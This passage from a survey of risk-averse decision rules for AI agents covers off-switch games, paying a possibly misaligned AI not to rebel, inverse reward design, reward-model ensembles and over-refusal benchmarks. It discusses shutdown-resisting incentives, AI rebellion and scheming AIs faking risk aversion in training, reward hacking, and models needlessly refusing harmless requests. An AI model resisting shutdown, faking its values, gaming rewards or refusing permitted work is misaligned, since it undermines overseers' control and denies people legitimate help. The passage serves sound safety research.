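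The off-switch game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In its main example, an AI assistant writes a program to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the program is of an old or a new type. All four combinations are equally likely.

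| | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell which type of program it has written. On average, running a program is worth −1 on version 1.0 and 2 on version 2.0, so the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an expected result of 1. If the assistant instead runs old programs without asking and asks only about new ones, the expected result rises to 1.75. Perfect cooperation with a perfectly rational person therefore requires the assistant to run programs without asking half the time.

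Giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the person knows only the first digit of the version number. When the person knows the full number, the pair does best if the assistant asks about one type of program and runs the other without asking. The expected result rises from 1 to 1.33, but the person has less control. Garber and colleagues also show that letting the assistant send the person a few messages can make it ask less often. If the assistant can tell the person everything it knows, always asking is one of the best policies.

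Risk aversion doesn't restore deference in the first example. Suppose the person keeps the same habit, and the assistant has written an old program. Running it yields 3 or −1, depending on the version, while asking yields 0 or −1. Asking is never better than running it, so no reasonable attitude to risk would make the assistant prefer to ask. With CVaR, if α is above two thirds, the assistant runs the program without asking. Below that, it switches itself off.

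These policies achieve the best payoffs, but Garber and colleagues argue that the policies can still be objectionable because the payoffs may not include everything people care about. The assistant here is also uncertain about the facts, not about what people want, so a rule averse only to disagreement among objectives would make no difference.

### Incomplete preferences and absolute priority

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that corrigibility requires uncertainty about the objective and two departures from ordinary utility theory. In their game, a robot learns a person's utilities from a message containing the person's preferences. They prove that if the person makes mistakes, the robot stays under supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about those utilities, rather than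 using a single best estimate like the one a standard neural network provides.

Their first departure is to drop the completeness axiom. A person may be unable to compare a quicker journey with a few trampled nests. If the robot's designers force a choice, the person may pick one option today and the other tomorrow. The robot will treat this inconsistency as error, which gives it a reason to defer less. People who choose at random between such options appear to be wrong half the time, twice the error rate at which the robot with the shortcut stopped waiting. Letting people answer that they can't compare two options removes this false evidence against their judgment.

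The other departure concerns shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues start from Elliott Thornley's results, which show that an agent that prefers its off button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and one that prefers the opposite will try to get them to press it. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Their solution is to make the agent prefer being off if the person says "shut down" and staying on otherwise. Obeying this instruction also has *lexical priority* over the agent's tasks, so no amount of success at a task can make up for disobeying.

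With ordinary utilities, some task would always be valuable enough to outweigh the instruction to shut down. Lexical priority prevents this by giving up the continuity axiom, which the worst-case rule also violates. But lexical priority protects the instruction whether or not shutting down is the certain option, while the worst-case rule favors whatever the agent scores as certain, which in the parcel example was finishing the trip.

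Giving obedience absolute priority has a drawback when the agent is unsure what people said. An agent that maximizes expected utility with this priority would sacrifice all its ordinary work to make disobedience one billionth less likely. It would also need to recognize the instruction reliably, and Benavoli and colleagues admit that such a preference, though simple to state, is hard to learn from data.

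### Paying an agent that may have the wrong objective

In 2026, Forethought proposed risk aversion as insurance for the people who build an AI, in case the AI turns out to be certain of a wrong objective. The AI would be averse to risk in money and other resources, and people would pay it to cooperate.

The proposal's main example uses the utility function from the first section, 1 − exp(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. The AI believes that a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success. Success would bring it almost unlimited wealth, but its utility can't exceed 1, and failure would leave it with nothing. Rebelling therefore has an expected utility of 0.5. If the AI cooperates, it expects people to keep their promise to pay it x dollars with a probability of only 51 percent. It prefers to cooperate if

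0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5

This requires exp(−0.01x) to be below 1/51, so x must be above 100 × log(51), or about $393. Forethought puts the necessary offer at about $394, equivalent to a wage of around 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments at 10 percent a year. An AI that valued each dollar equally would demand more than 98 percent of the universe's resources for the same deal.

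The example works only if the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to win. If the two probabilities were equal, no finite sum would be enough. The exact degree of risk aversion matters less. An AI with a coefficient of 0.000001 instead of 0.01 would accept about $3.9 million, which Forethought still considers affordable for very capable labor.

Too much risk aversion causes a different problem, which is that the AI may steal a small sum because theft is more reliable than cooperation. Suppose the AI can cooperate for a 51 percent chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of getting away with it. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01, these options have expected utilities of 0.50 and 0.09, so the AI cooperates. If the coefficient were above about 0.07, it would steal the $10, because the extra money from cooperating would add too little utility to make up for the lower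 chance of getting it.

An AI that cares about the world may also be risk-averse about its goals. Suppose it likes blue paperclips, dislikes red ones equally, and applies the same utility function to the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. It would give up a near certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones. Forethought warns that a risk-averse AI devoted only to human welfare might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good, because the instruction slightly raised the chance of a terrible future. Such an AI might even try to cause human extinction to rule out something worse. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with an unconstrained goal of maximizing welfare.

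The AI in this example is risk-averse about resources, not about its objective. It is certain of its one objective, so applying CVaR or the entropic rule across its candidate objectives would not change its behavior, and it would rebel if it valued resources linearly. Forethought's method could help in a case like Carey's, where the agent is confidently wrong, because it doesn't depend on the agent suspecting an error. However, training must give the agent the right attitude to money even though it has failed to give it the right objective. Forethought thinks this is plausible because the attitude is simple and easy to reward accurately, and because many different degrees of it would work.

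Critics doubt that paying a risk-averse AI would keep it from rebelling. A scheming AI could fake risk aversion during training, just as it could fake good values. People can pay only for work they can judge, and alignment research, where they most need help, is among the hardest work to judge. Running a large company or negotiating a slowdown in AI development requires taking risks with resources, which a risk-averse AI might avoid. If small payments satisfy an AI, an enemy may also be able to bribe it with small payments. Payments may also only delay a rebellion until it is more likely to succeed.

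Defenders of the proposal have answers to most of these objections. People could pay for research years later, once they know whether it was sound. Hedge funds already give cautious traders incentives to take risks with the fund's money, and companies could do the same with AIs. An enemy couldn't outbid people by promising more, because above a few hundred dollars the AI cares almost entirely about whether the offer is credible.

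The objection about delay is harder to answer. An AI that was sure of receiving $800 would have a utility of 0.9997, so it would rebel only if it thought its chance of success was above 99.97 percent. A sufficiently powerful AI could be that confident. Forethought accepts this and hopes that by then people would have used earlier, weaker AIs to learn how to build one with the right objective.

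## Experiments with cautious agents

A robot in an experiment has to form its beliefs from evidence, whereas the rules of the off-switch game specify them. Researchers who know the true reward function can then measure the benefits and drawbacks of caution.

### A reward function as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built an early robot of this kind for *Inverse Reward Design*. In their example, a designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward function that works on her training maps, which contain only dirt, grass and targets. The function gives the robot no reason to avoid lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive into lava if it later encounters any.

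The robot can instead treat Alice's function as evidence about what she wanted. The paper assumes that designers tend to write functions that lead to good behavior on their training maps. Let w be the true weights on the features of the terrain. The probability that Alice writes a proxy w̃ is then proportional to exp(β × w·φ(w̃)). Here φ(w̃) counts how much of each feature the robot meets on the training maps when it optimizes w̃, so w·φ(w̃) is the true reward of that behavior. The number β measures how good Alice is at designing reward functions. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

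P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ(w̃)) / Z(w)

Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy Alice could have written. No training map contains lava, so the lava entry of φ is zero for all of these proxies, and the weight on lava disappears from both the exponential and Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for this weight equals its prior, so the robot learns nothing about lava from Alice's function. If two features always occur together in training, the robot also can't tell which of them she cared about.

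Z(w) is hard to compute because every term requires solving a planning problem. The robot can estimate Z(w) from a sample of proxies, or it can treat the behavior that Alice's proxy produces as if she had demonstrated it, and infer the weights from that behavior.

The robot plans by drawing a sample of weights from the posterior and applying the worst-case rule to it. It can take the minimum once for a whole route or separately at each step. Suppose a route crosses two unfamiliar terrains. One sampled reward function scores them 5 and −5, and another scores them −5 and 5. Both give the route a total of 0, so the minimum for the whole route is 0. If the robot takes the minimum at each step, it gets −5 twice, for a total of −10.

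In preliminary tests, the step-by-step minimum was substantially more robust. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because the robot has only a limited sample of weights. Suppose there are three unfamiliar terrains, and each sampled reward function has a 20 percent chance of penalizing any one of them heavily. With ten samples, there is a 71 percent chance that all three terrains are heavily penalized by at least one function each, but only an 8 percent chance that the same function penalizes all three. The step-by-step minimum makes up for a crude approximation of the posterior, so its advantage doesn't show that more pessimism would help a robot that had the exact posterior. The results also depended on the zero point from which the robot measured reward.

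### Lavaland

The main experiment used grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava, 66.5 percent dirt and 28.5 percent grass. There were four versions:

| Version | What the designer's function uses | What goes wrong on the test maps |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Labels for the terrain types | Lava appears for the first time |
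| Reward hacking | Labels from two sensors that always agreed in training | Lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other |
| Raw observations | A predictor fitted to 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target, each with 50 readings | The predictor gives lava an arbitrary reward |
| Classifier features | A classifier that sorts the readings into dirt, grass and target | The classifier has to call lava one of the three |

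The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. In the first two versions, the cautious robot reliably avoided lava, while a robot that took the proxy literally often touched it. The results with raw observations were much the same, even though the robot's data didn't mark lava as a separate terrain type.

Both robots did much worse with classifier features. The classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target, which attracted the literal robot. The cautious robot had to explain behavior planned on the classifier's labels using a reward function that was linear in the raw readings, while also working out where that function was unreliable. The method also needs the prior to include something close to the true reward function. According to the paper, probably no linear function would fit if the robot saw terrain only as color values.

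Lavaland favored caution because the new terrain was always bad. A robot that never moved would also have avoided all the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold too. The experiment shows that a robot can find the places where its proxy is unreliable without being given a list of them. Whether it should avoid those places depends on how often new things are harmful and how harmful they are.

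The experiment also changed two things at once, because the cautious robot had both a posterior and a worst-case rule, and the literal robot had neither. If the prior for the weight on lava is centered on zero, a robot that maximizes expected reward will treat lava as neutral and cross it whenever that is shorter, so it is the worst-case rule that makes the cautious robot avoid lava. But if unfamiliar terrain is harmful on average under the prior, maximizing expected reward may be enough to make a robot avoid it, as Armstrong argued.

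A designer could also let an agent learn from experience how cautious to be in unfamiliar situations. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) train several policies on familiar situations. The policies agree in those situations and tend to disagree in others, so disagreement is a sign that a situation is unfamiliar. Another policy receives only the values that the first policies give to each action, and learns what to do when they disagree. It becomes cautious if the unfamiliar situations in its training gave low rewards, and bold if they gave high ones. It would learn to avoid new things in Lavaland and to approach them on maps full of gold.

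### Asking about batches of maps

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key to using such a posterior well. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combined questions with cautious planning. The agent crosses 12-by-12 grids whose squares have several features. In each query it offers a few reward functions, and the answer is whichever leads to the best behavior on a given map. The agent asks the same query about every map in a batch, updates its posterior after each answer and carries that posterior over to the next batch. A program that knew the true reward function supplied the answers, which were probably more reliable than a person's would be.

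An earlier method used a single map for all its queries. It came close to the best behavior after about 50 queries but never fully identified the true reward function, because one map doesn't show every feature. With batches of ten maps, Liampas's agent identified the function after one query, which amounted to ten answers.

Liampas also gave the same posterior to two planners, one that maximized expected reward and one that was cautious. While the agent was still unsure of the reward function, the cautious planner took routes with more certain rewards but earned much less true reward. This loss disappeared once the agent was almost sure of the function, which was also when the other planner's behavior became optimal.

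The mildest of the four cautious settings, which subtracted the variance of the reward from its average, did best. An agent that subtracted 100 times the variance stayed near its starting square, as did one that used the worst of 100 sampled reward functions. This failure is called *blindness to success*. Liampas adds that an agent with a large enough penalty might choose a harmful action because that action's reward was certain, much as the robot with the parcel disabled its switch.

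In another experiment, new features appeared with every batch. While the agent was very unsure, the cautious planner's rewards had about half the variance of the other planner's. This confirms that the cautious planner worked as Liampas intended, but high variance isn't harmful in itself. The new features were ones that had been zero on all earlier maps, and nothing made them bad the way lava is.

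### Imitation with good and bad posteriors

Other researchers have applied CVaR to agents that learn from demonstrations. In 2020, Brown and colleagues introduced a method that mixes CVaR with expected reward. It solves a linear program and works for small problems in which the agent knows the effects of its actions. In 2021, Javed and colleagues extended the method to continuous movement and unknown effects.

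A successor, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026), shows when this caution is useful. The researchers ran agents on 100 random grids of 64 squares, each with its own reward. Each agent saw five demonstrations of five steps, so it had evidence about at most 25 squares. The researchers computed the posterior in three ways and derived two policies from each, one that maximized expected reward and one that maximized CVaR at level 0.1. They scaled the true returns so that a random policy gets 0 and the best possible policy gets 100.

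| Method for computing the posterior | Squares whose true reward lies in the 90% interval | True return when maximizing expected reward | True return when maximizing CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk (slow, nearly exact) | 89% | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| QVIRL (their new, faster approximation) | 90% | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| AVRIL (an older approximation) | 52% | −22.2 | 36.7 |

With the nearly exact posterior, caution made no measurable difference. With the new approximation, it seems to have lowered the return by about 4 points, though each of the two returns has a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference could be due to chance. AVRIL is badly overconfident, and an agent that trusted it did worse than one that moved at random. With AVRIL, CVaR raised the return by 59 points, but replacing AVRIL with the new approximation raised it by 93 points without any risk aversion.

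The grids also include a case like the pot of gold, with measured returns. Policies that are optimal for the true reward function often cross squares that no demonstration reached. Over the worst tenth of the nearly exact posterior, their average return was −4, compared with 62 for the cautious policy, so an agent that maximizes CVaR would reject them.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models can get several candidate reward functions by training an *ensemble*, a group of reward models that learn from the same or similar data. They then need a rule for combining the models' scores. In early experiments, Thomas Coste and others tried the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cautious rules reduced reward hacking, in which a language model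 learns to exploit errors in its reward model. Jacob Eisenstein and others reached similar conclusions, but found that the minimum could do worse than the mean if the ensemble was small or its members were too similar.

Later methods build these rules into training. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) includes reward uncertainty in the objective the language model learns to maximize. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the lowest reward across an ensemble in a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model.

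Hahami and colleagues show that the three early rules are all versions of the entropic rule, with the mean and the minimum at its two extremes. The variance penalty is exact if the members' scores are normally distributed, but it can be too large if they aren't. For the robot's shortcut, the entropic score never falls below −30, the score under H2. The variance-penalized score, 6 − 72θ, falls below −30 once θ exceeds 0.5, although no mixture of the two hypotheses could make the shortcut that bad. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because with five members the estimate of the variance is off by about 71 percent, and finer details of the distribution are even harder to estimate. Their paper is a derivation and includes no experiments.

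### Errors that every member shares

Reward models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) explains why this limits every rule for combining them into an ensemble. Each model's score for an answer is the sum of the answer's true quality, an error shared by all the models, and an individual error. Averaging the scores reduces the individual errors but leaves the shared error unchanged. Disagreement between the models reflects only their individual errors, so they can agree closely and still be wrong.

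Scores alone can't reveal an error that every member shares. Suppose every member scores confident answers 2 points too high. The scores would be the same if confident answers really were 2 points better and the members scored them correctly. So any rule that uses only the scores must treat the two cases alike, whether it takes the mean, takes the minimum or penalizes disagreement.

The same problem makes extra members less useful. If the errors of J members have the same variance and an average correlation of ρ, averaging them removes as much error as averaging J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent members would. With a correlation of 0.5, five members are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and even a very large number is equivalent to no more than 2. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four real models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

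Searching for high scores makes the remaining error worse. Suppose a system generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. If errors are normally distributed, this score overstates the answer's quality on average by at most √(2 log K) standard deviations of the ensemble's error, or 2.6 for 32 answers. Adding members whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 cannot reduce that standard deviation by more than 29 percent. With heavy-tailed errors, the overstatement can be much larger.

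Afrin and Shihab also compared the rules directly. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and an ensemble of five models scored them. For 44 of the problems, at least one answer was correct. Choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer for 12 of these, and choosing by the minimum or by the variance penalty gave one for 13 each. A difference of one problem is no reason to prefer the cautious rules. The test was also small, and the language model was weak, solving only 3 percent of the problems on a typical attempt. Still, using all five scoring models together led to correct choices about 3 percentage points more often than using a single one did on average.

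Finding a shared error requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a check of the mathematics. If that check is noisy, its noise looks just like a shared error, because it shifts the apparent error of every member by the same amount. Afrin and Shihab therefore propose using two checks whose errors are independent.

### How language models handle risk

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (November 2026), Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues published a broad test of how language models choose under uncertainty. They offered nine models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, and varied the sure amount to find each model's certainty equivalent. If the gamble pays 20 tokens or nothing, a risk-neutral model should switch to the sure option at about 10 tokens.

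Newer models were generally closer to risk neutrality. Across several ways of asking, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.6 tokens on average and GPT-5.6 at 9.5, which the test's one-token steps can't distinguish from 10. Newer models' answers also changed less when the researchers reworded the question. Mikaelson and colleagues think both changes happened because models increasingly compute the expected value and act on it. Most older models could compute it too, but they more often based their choice on the story instead.

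Some models were still cautious, especially at high stakes. When the stakes rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from risk neutrality to giving up about 8 percent of the expected value for certainty, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from giving up about 5 percent to about 15 percent. Some models were also more cautious when choosing for people. Opus 5 valued the 20-token gamble at 9.1 tokens for itself, 8.0 for a human and 9.5 for another AI system, while GPT-5.6 Sol valued it at 9.5 in all three cases.

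Opus 5 was also strongly risk-averse in six of thirteen realistic scenarios. In one, an AI system can choose to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take an even chance of 80 or 10. The gamble has an expected value of 45, but Opus 5 sometimes chose the 14. It explained that independence wasn't something to maximize, since oversight catches its mistakes. Opus 5 didn't treat the number of unreviewed decisions as a measure of value, so a model could make the same choice without being risk-averse. Such explanations may also not reflect what produced the choice.

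### Needless refusals

Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many of these questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. It refused every time when the tokens were for itself and nothing else depended on them, and up to a third of the time even for gambles presented without a story. Opus 5 refused none of its 17,750 questions.

Refusal rates on harmless requests vary widely with the test. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six current models refused at most 2.8 percent of the requests in XSTest, an older test of over-refusal. The same models refused between 15 and 45 percent of the requests in FalseReject, a newer collection of harmless requests that are easy to mistake for harmful ones.

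Models differ even more on biology. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless research prompts 92 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused them 42 percent of the time. On the full set, which also includes harmful prompts, Mistral Large 3 and Amazon Nova Pro each refused less than 1 percent of the time. One change to the prompts' framing raised Nova Pro's refusal rate to 87 percent.

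### Is this uncertainty about the objective?

Very little of this behavior is evidence of aversion to uncertainty about the objective. Mikaelson and colleagues state the odds of every gamble, so they measure aversion to uncertainty about outcomes, like that of the robot that refuses to cross the old bridge. A model that is more careful with a person's tokens may expect people to dislike risk, in which case it would be maximizing expected utility with its best guess at their utility function.

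Many refusals have simpler explanations. On OR-Bench-Hard, another test of over-refusal, a separate classifier blocked 17.4 percent of the requests to Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2 percent. About three quarters of the apparent caution therefore came from the classifier. Opus 5.5 refused the question about independent decisions 89 percent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 percent of the time when the sure option came first. The order of the options isn't evidence of what people want, so uncertainty about their wishes can't explain the difference.

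The wording of refusals is weak evidence too. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected 144 unexplained refusals from GPT-4o, an older model, and 72 percent of them were identical. A stock sentence is not evidence that the model considered several interpretations of what the user wanted. Newer models explain their refusals more often, but giving reasons can also be a learned habit.

Two of Mikaelson and colleagues' observations fit objective uncertainty better. Choices were unstable in scenarios that left the goal open, and in some of these, most of the instability came from adding a sentence stating what to maximize. Choices hardly changed under any rewording when the scenario specified a serious consequence, such as a bridge closing. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick treated the decision maker's attitude to risk as unspecified in bare gambles and often defaulted to caution, but it took more risks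 once a scenario described who was deciding and why.

Both patterns suggest that some models respond to missing information about the goal. But a model that maximized expected reward would also change its choice when it learned more about the goal, so the patterns don't show that the models give extra weight to the goals under which a choice would go badly. A direct test would have to keep each option's average value the same while varying how much its value differs across the possible goals.

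### Comparison with the theorems

According to the theorems about wrong posteriors, caution is insurance that an agent with the right posterior doesn't need. The results of Bajgar and colleagues fit this well, since CVaR made no clear difference with the nearly exact posterior but helped a lot with the overconfident one. Caution helped even where the guarantee didn't apply. At level 0.1, the guarantee covers probabilities up to ten times too low, but AVRIL gave the true rewards a density about 170 times lower, on a geometric average, than the nearly exact method did.

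The theoretical guarantees for pessimism favor cautious agents when the agents' evidence covers the good options. Lavaland met this condition by design, because its training maps contained everything good and everything missing from them was lava. Liampas's maps could contain good surprises, and the cautious planner lost reward on them until it had learned enough. The theory also implies that this loss disappears with learning, because CVaR and the entropic rule both approach the expected reward as the posterior settles on one reward function.

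Ensembles fail in the same cases that the theorems don't cover. CVaR can't account for a candidate objective that has zero probability, and the minimum over an ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members share. The earlier calculation, in which taking the lowest of five scores removed almost every large error, assumed that the errors were independent. Four models that are equivalent to only one and a half independent models are far from meeting that assumption.

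The experiments don't test the prediction that a moderately cautious agent will give up more for an answer and an extremely cautious one will give up less. Liampas's agent chose its questions for the information they would provide, regardless of its planner's attitude to risk. In Mikaelson and colleagues' gambles, a model could take the sure amount or the risk, but it couldn't give up a few tokens to find out what the person wanted.

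## How much risk aversion, and measured from what baseline

Liampas's most cautious agents hardly left their starting squares. Critics of risk aversion expect this from any agent that considers a wide range of objectives. People care about so many things that almost any new plan is a disaster under some candidate reward function. Suppose a new plan has an independent 1 percent chance of being a disaster under each candidate. If the agent draws 10 candidates from its posterior, the chance that the plan is a disaster under at least one of them is about 10 percent. With 100 candidates the chance is 63 percent, and with 1,000 it is nearly 100 percent. An agent that uses the worst-case rule therefore becomes more timid when its designers give it a larger sample, even though its beliefs are the same.

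Standing still also scores badly under some candidate objectives. If the robot is carrying medicine, somebody may suffer because it didn't move. With a broad enough set of candidates, every plan has a terrible worst case. The worst-case rule then either ranks all plans equal or picks the one whose worst case is slightly less bad, so the choice depends on the least plausible candidates in the set.

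### The dispute over the precautionary principle

Lawyers and philosophers have had the same argument about the precautionary principle, under which regulators should act against possible harms before anyone has proved them. According to the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, the strong version of the principle covers even threats that are neither serious nor irreversible, and it reverses the burden of proof. Sunstein (2003) objects in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that this version "leads in no direction at all", because regulating and not regulating both create risks, so the principle forbids both.

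In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower principle, under which the worst-case rule applies only when decision makers have little reliable information about probabilities, care little about gains beyond what they can guarantee, and could face unacceptable outcomes if they chose differently. The threats also have to be realistic. A robot delivering a parcel might meet these conditions. Its probability of 0.1 for H2 came mostly from its prior, the 6 extra points may not matter much, and trampled nests may be unacceptable. If the shortcut could save somebody's life, the robot would no longer meet the condition about gains. *There is no core to precaution* gives reasons to doubt that any single rule can capture sensible precaution, and describes a handful of practices from navigation instead.

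The philosopher Jeroen Hopster finds that scholars on both sides agree that only realistic threats justify precaution. For an agent with many candidate objectives, this suggests dropping the improbable ones, but which ones get dropped can depend on how finely the designers divide them. Suppose they split H2 into 100 versions, one for each species of bird that people might care about, and give each a probability of 0.1 percent. A rule that drops every candidate below 1 percent would then drop all 100, although together they are as probable as H2 was before the split. Cohen and Hutter's method is safer here because it adds candidates until their total probability passes a limit.

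Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the worst-case rule a terrible idea for regulation in general but attractive under certain conditions. One is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis may then also favor avoiding them, just as a robot that maximizes expected reward avoids the shortcut once the probability of H2 exceeds 0.15. The worst-case rule makes more difference when nobody can assign probabilities. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* argues that such situations exist and may include some of the problems AI raises.

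Gaskett's 2003 experiments, which Cohen and Hutter cite, also count against extreme caution. Maximizing the worst-case return could do more harm than good. If every route carries even a small chance of a fatal fall, they all have the same worst case, and the agent has no reason to prefer a wide road to a cliff edge. Gaskett proposed a milder rule, under which the agent assumes that at each later step it will take its worst action with some fixed probability and its best action otherwise. Gaskett studied uncertain outcomes, not uncertain objectives, but the worst-case rule ignores probabilities in both cases.

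None of this is a strong objection to moderate risk aversion. Suppose a plan scores very badly under 1 percent of the posterior. That share stays about the same however many candidate objectives the agent draws, and CVaR at level 0.1 raises its weight only to 10 percent. The agent can still choose the plan if it scores well enough under the other candidates.

### Every cautious rule has a baseline

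Even a moderately cautious agent needs a baseline for measuring gains and losses. In the section on axioms, adding 40 to every score under H2 reversed the robot's worst-case choice but not its ranking by expected score. The appendix to *Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, attributes this kind of reversal to the fact that the zero point of learned rewards is arbitrary. If designers add a constant c₁ to every score under H1 and c₂ to every score under H2, each plan's expected score changes by the same amount, 0.9c₁ + 0.1c₂. But if c₁ and c₂ differ, the plans' lowest scores can change by different amounts.

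These constants can come from a trivial choice in how the designers code the terrain. If they count dirt as 1 instead of 0, each candidate adds its own weight on dirt to the score.

The choice of constants can even determine which plan has the best worst case. Suppose the designers choose one plan as the baseline and, under each hypothesis, subtract its score from every plan's score. The baseline then scores 0 under both hypotheses, so its worst case is 0. Any other plan has a positive worst case only if it beats the baseline under both. Each entry in the following table is a plan's lowest score after the subtraction, assuming the robot can't ask.

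| Baseline | Known path | New terrain | Stay still | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying still | 4 | −30 | 0 | Known path |
| Known path | 0 | −34 | −4 | Known path |
| New terrain | −6 | 0 | −10 | New terrain |

If the robot uses the new terrain as its baseline, it walks over the nests out of caution, because the known path would lose 6 points under H1.

The same is true of milder rules. CVaR, the entropic rule and the variance penalty all value the baseline plan at exactly 0, and they never value another plan at more than its expected advantage over the baseline. The known path's expected advantage over the new terrain is −2, so if the new terrain is the baseline, no amount of risk aversion will make the robot take the path. Making an agent more risk-averse can move it to its baseline, but never away from it. Designers who argue only about the degree of caution may therefore overlook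 the choice of baseline, which matters more.

### Candidates for the baseline

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three baselines. The simplest gives the initial state a score of 0 under every candidate, so an agent whose candidates disagree widely tends to stay where it is. They consider this desirable, but it is open to the inaction objection. Suppose that under one hypothesis somebody urgently needs the robot's medicine, so taking the known path is 54 points better than staying still. Under another, the robot's footsteps annoy people, so taking the path is 1 point worse. The worst-case rule keeps the robot where it is, even if the first hypothesis is far more probable, because staying still scores 0 under both hypotheses, despite the harm of not delivering the medicine.

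Their second baseline is the average of what the agent would have encountered by following the designer's reward function on the training maps. An unsure agent then tries to reproduce its training experience. The robot would take the known path and deliver the medicine. This baseline worked best in preliminary tests with Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the training and test maps were similar, so the agent could usually find a route like those it had trained on. They expect the right baseline to depend on the situation. Zhu and colleagues use a similar reference point for learned rewards. However, this kind of baseline hides any harm that was already common in training.

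The third option compares a route with all the available routes. Under each hypothesis, the agent takes the route's reward and subtracts the logarithm of the sum of exp(reward) over all routes, which roughly controls for how much reward is available. If the robot's three plans are its only routes, this logarithm is log(e⁴ + e¹⁰ + e⁰), or about 10.003, under H1 and about 4.02 under H2. These values are almost the same as the best plan's scores, 10 under H1 and 4 under H2.

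Subtracting those best scores gives *minimax regret*, an old rule from decision theory. A plan's regret under a hypothesis is how far it falls short of the best plan for that hypothesis, and the agent chooses the plan with the smallest maximum regret. The known path has a maximum regret of 6, compared with 10 for staying still and 34 for the new terrain, so the robot takes the path. Adding a constant to every score under a hypothesis raises the best score by the same amount, so regret doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of zero.

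Minimax regret has a different weakness. Suppose the robot could also drain the wetland and build a road, which would score 50 under H1 and −100 under H2.

| Plan | Regret under H1 | Regret under H2 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known path | 46 | 0 | 46 |
| New terrain | 40 | 34 | 40 |
| Stay still | 50 | 4 | 50 |
| Build a road | 0 | 104 | 104 |

The robot now takes the shortcut over the nests, although it has learned nothing new about the birds and doesn't build the road. An agent that can think of many extreme plans will keep changing its standard of comparison in this way.

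Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, counts both the worst-case rule and minimax regret as versions of precaution. The two can recommend different plans, so a designer who wants to be cautious still has to choose between them. For an agent that can imagine many possibilities, measuring from a fixed and familiar baseline seems safer than using minimax regret. The baseline should be a plan that people would accept if the agent could learn nothing more about what they want.

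### The same robot under four rules

The next table uses the original scores again, with staying still at 0 and no option to ask. It shows the settings at which the robot takes the known path under each rule.

| Rule | Original example | If H2 has probability 0.01 | If every score is ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | α below 0.67 | α below 0.067 | α below 0.67 |
| Variance penalty | weight above 0.014 | weight above 0.35 | weight above 0.0014 |
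| Entropic rule | θ above 0.022 | θ above 0.115 | θ above 0.0022 |
| Worst case over a set with total probability above β | β of 0.9 or more | β of 0.99 or more | β of 0.9 or more |

The levels α and β are probabilities, so they don't depend on the unit of reward. The variance weight and θ do depend on it, so a value that worked for one robot doesn't carry over to another whose designers used a different scale. The thresholds also depend on the baseline. If the robot applies the rules to regret, it takes the path when α is below 0.57 or θ is above 0.030.

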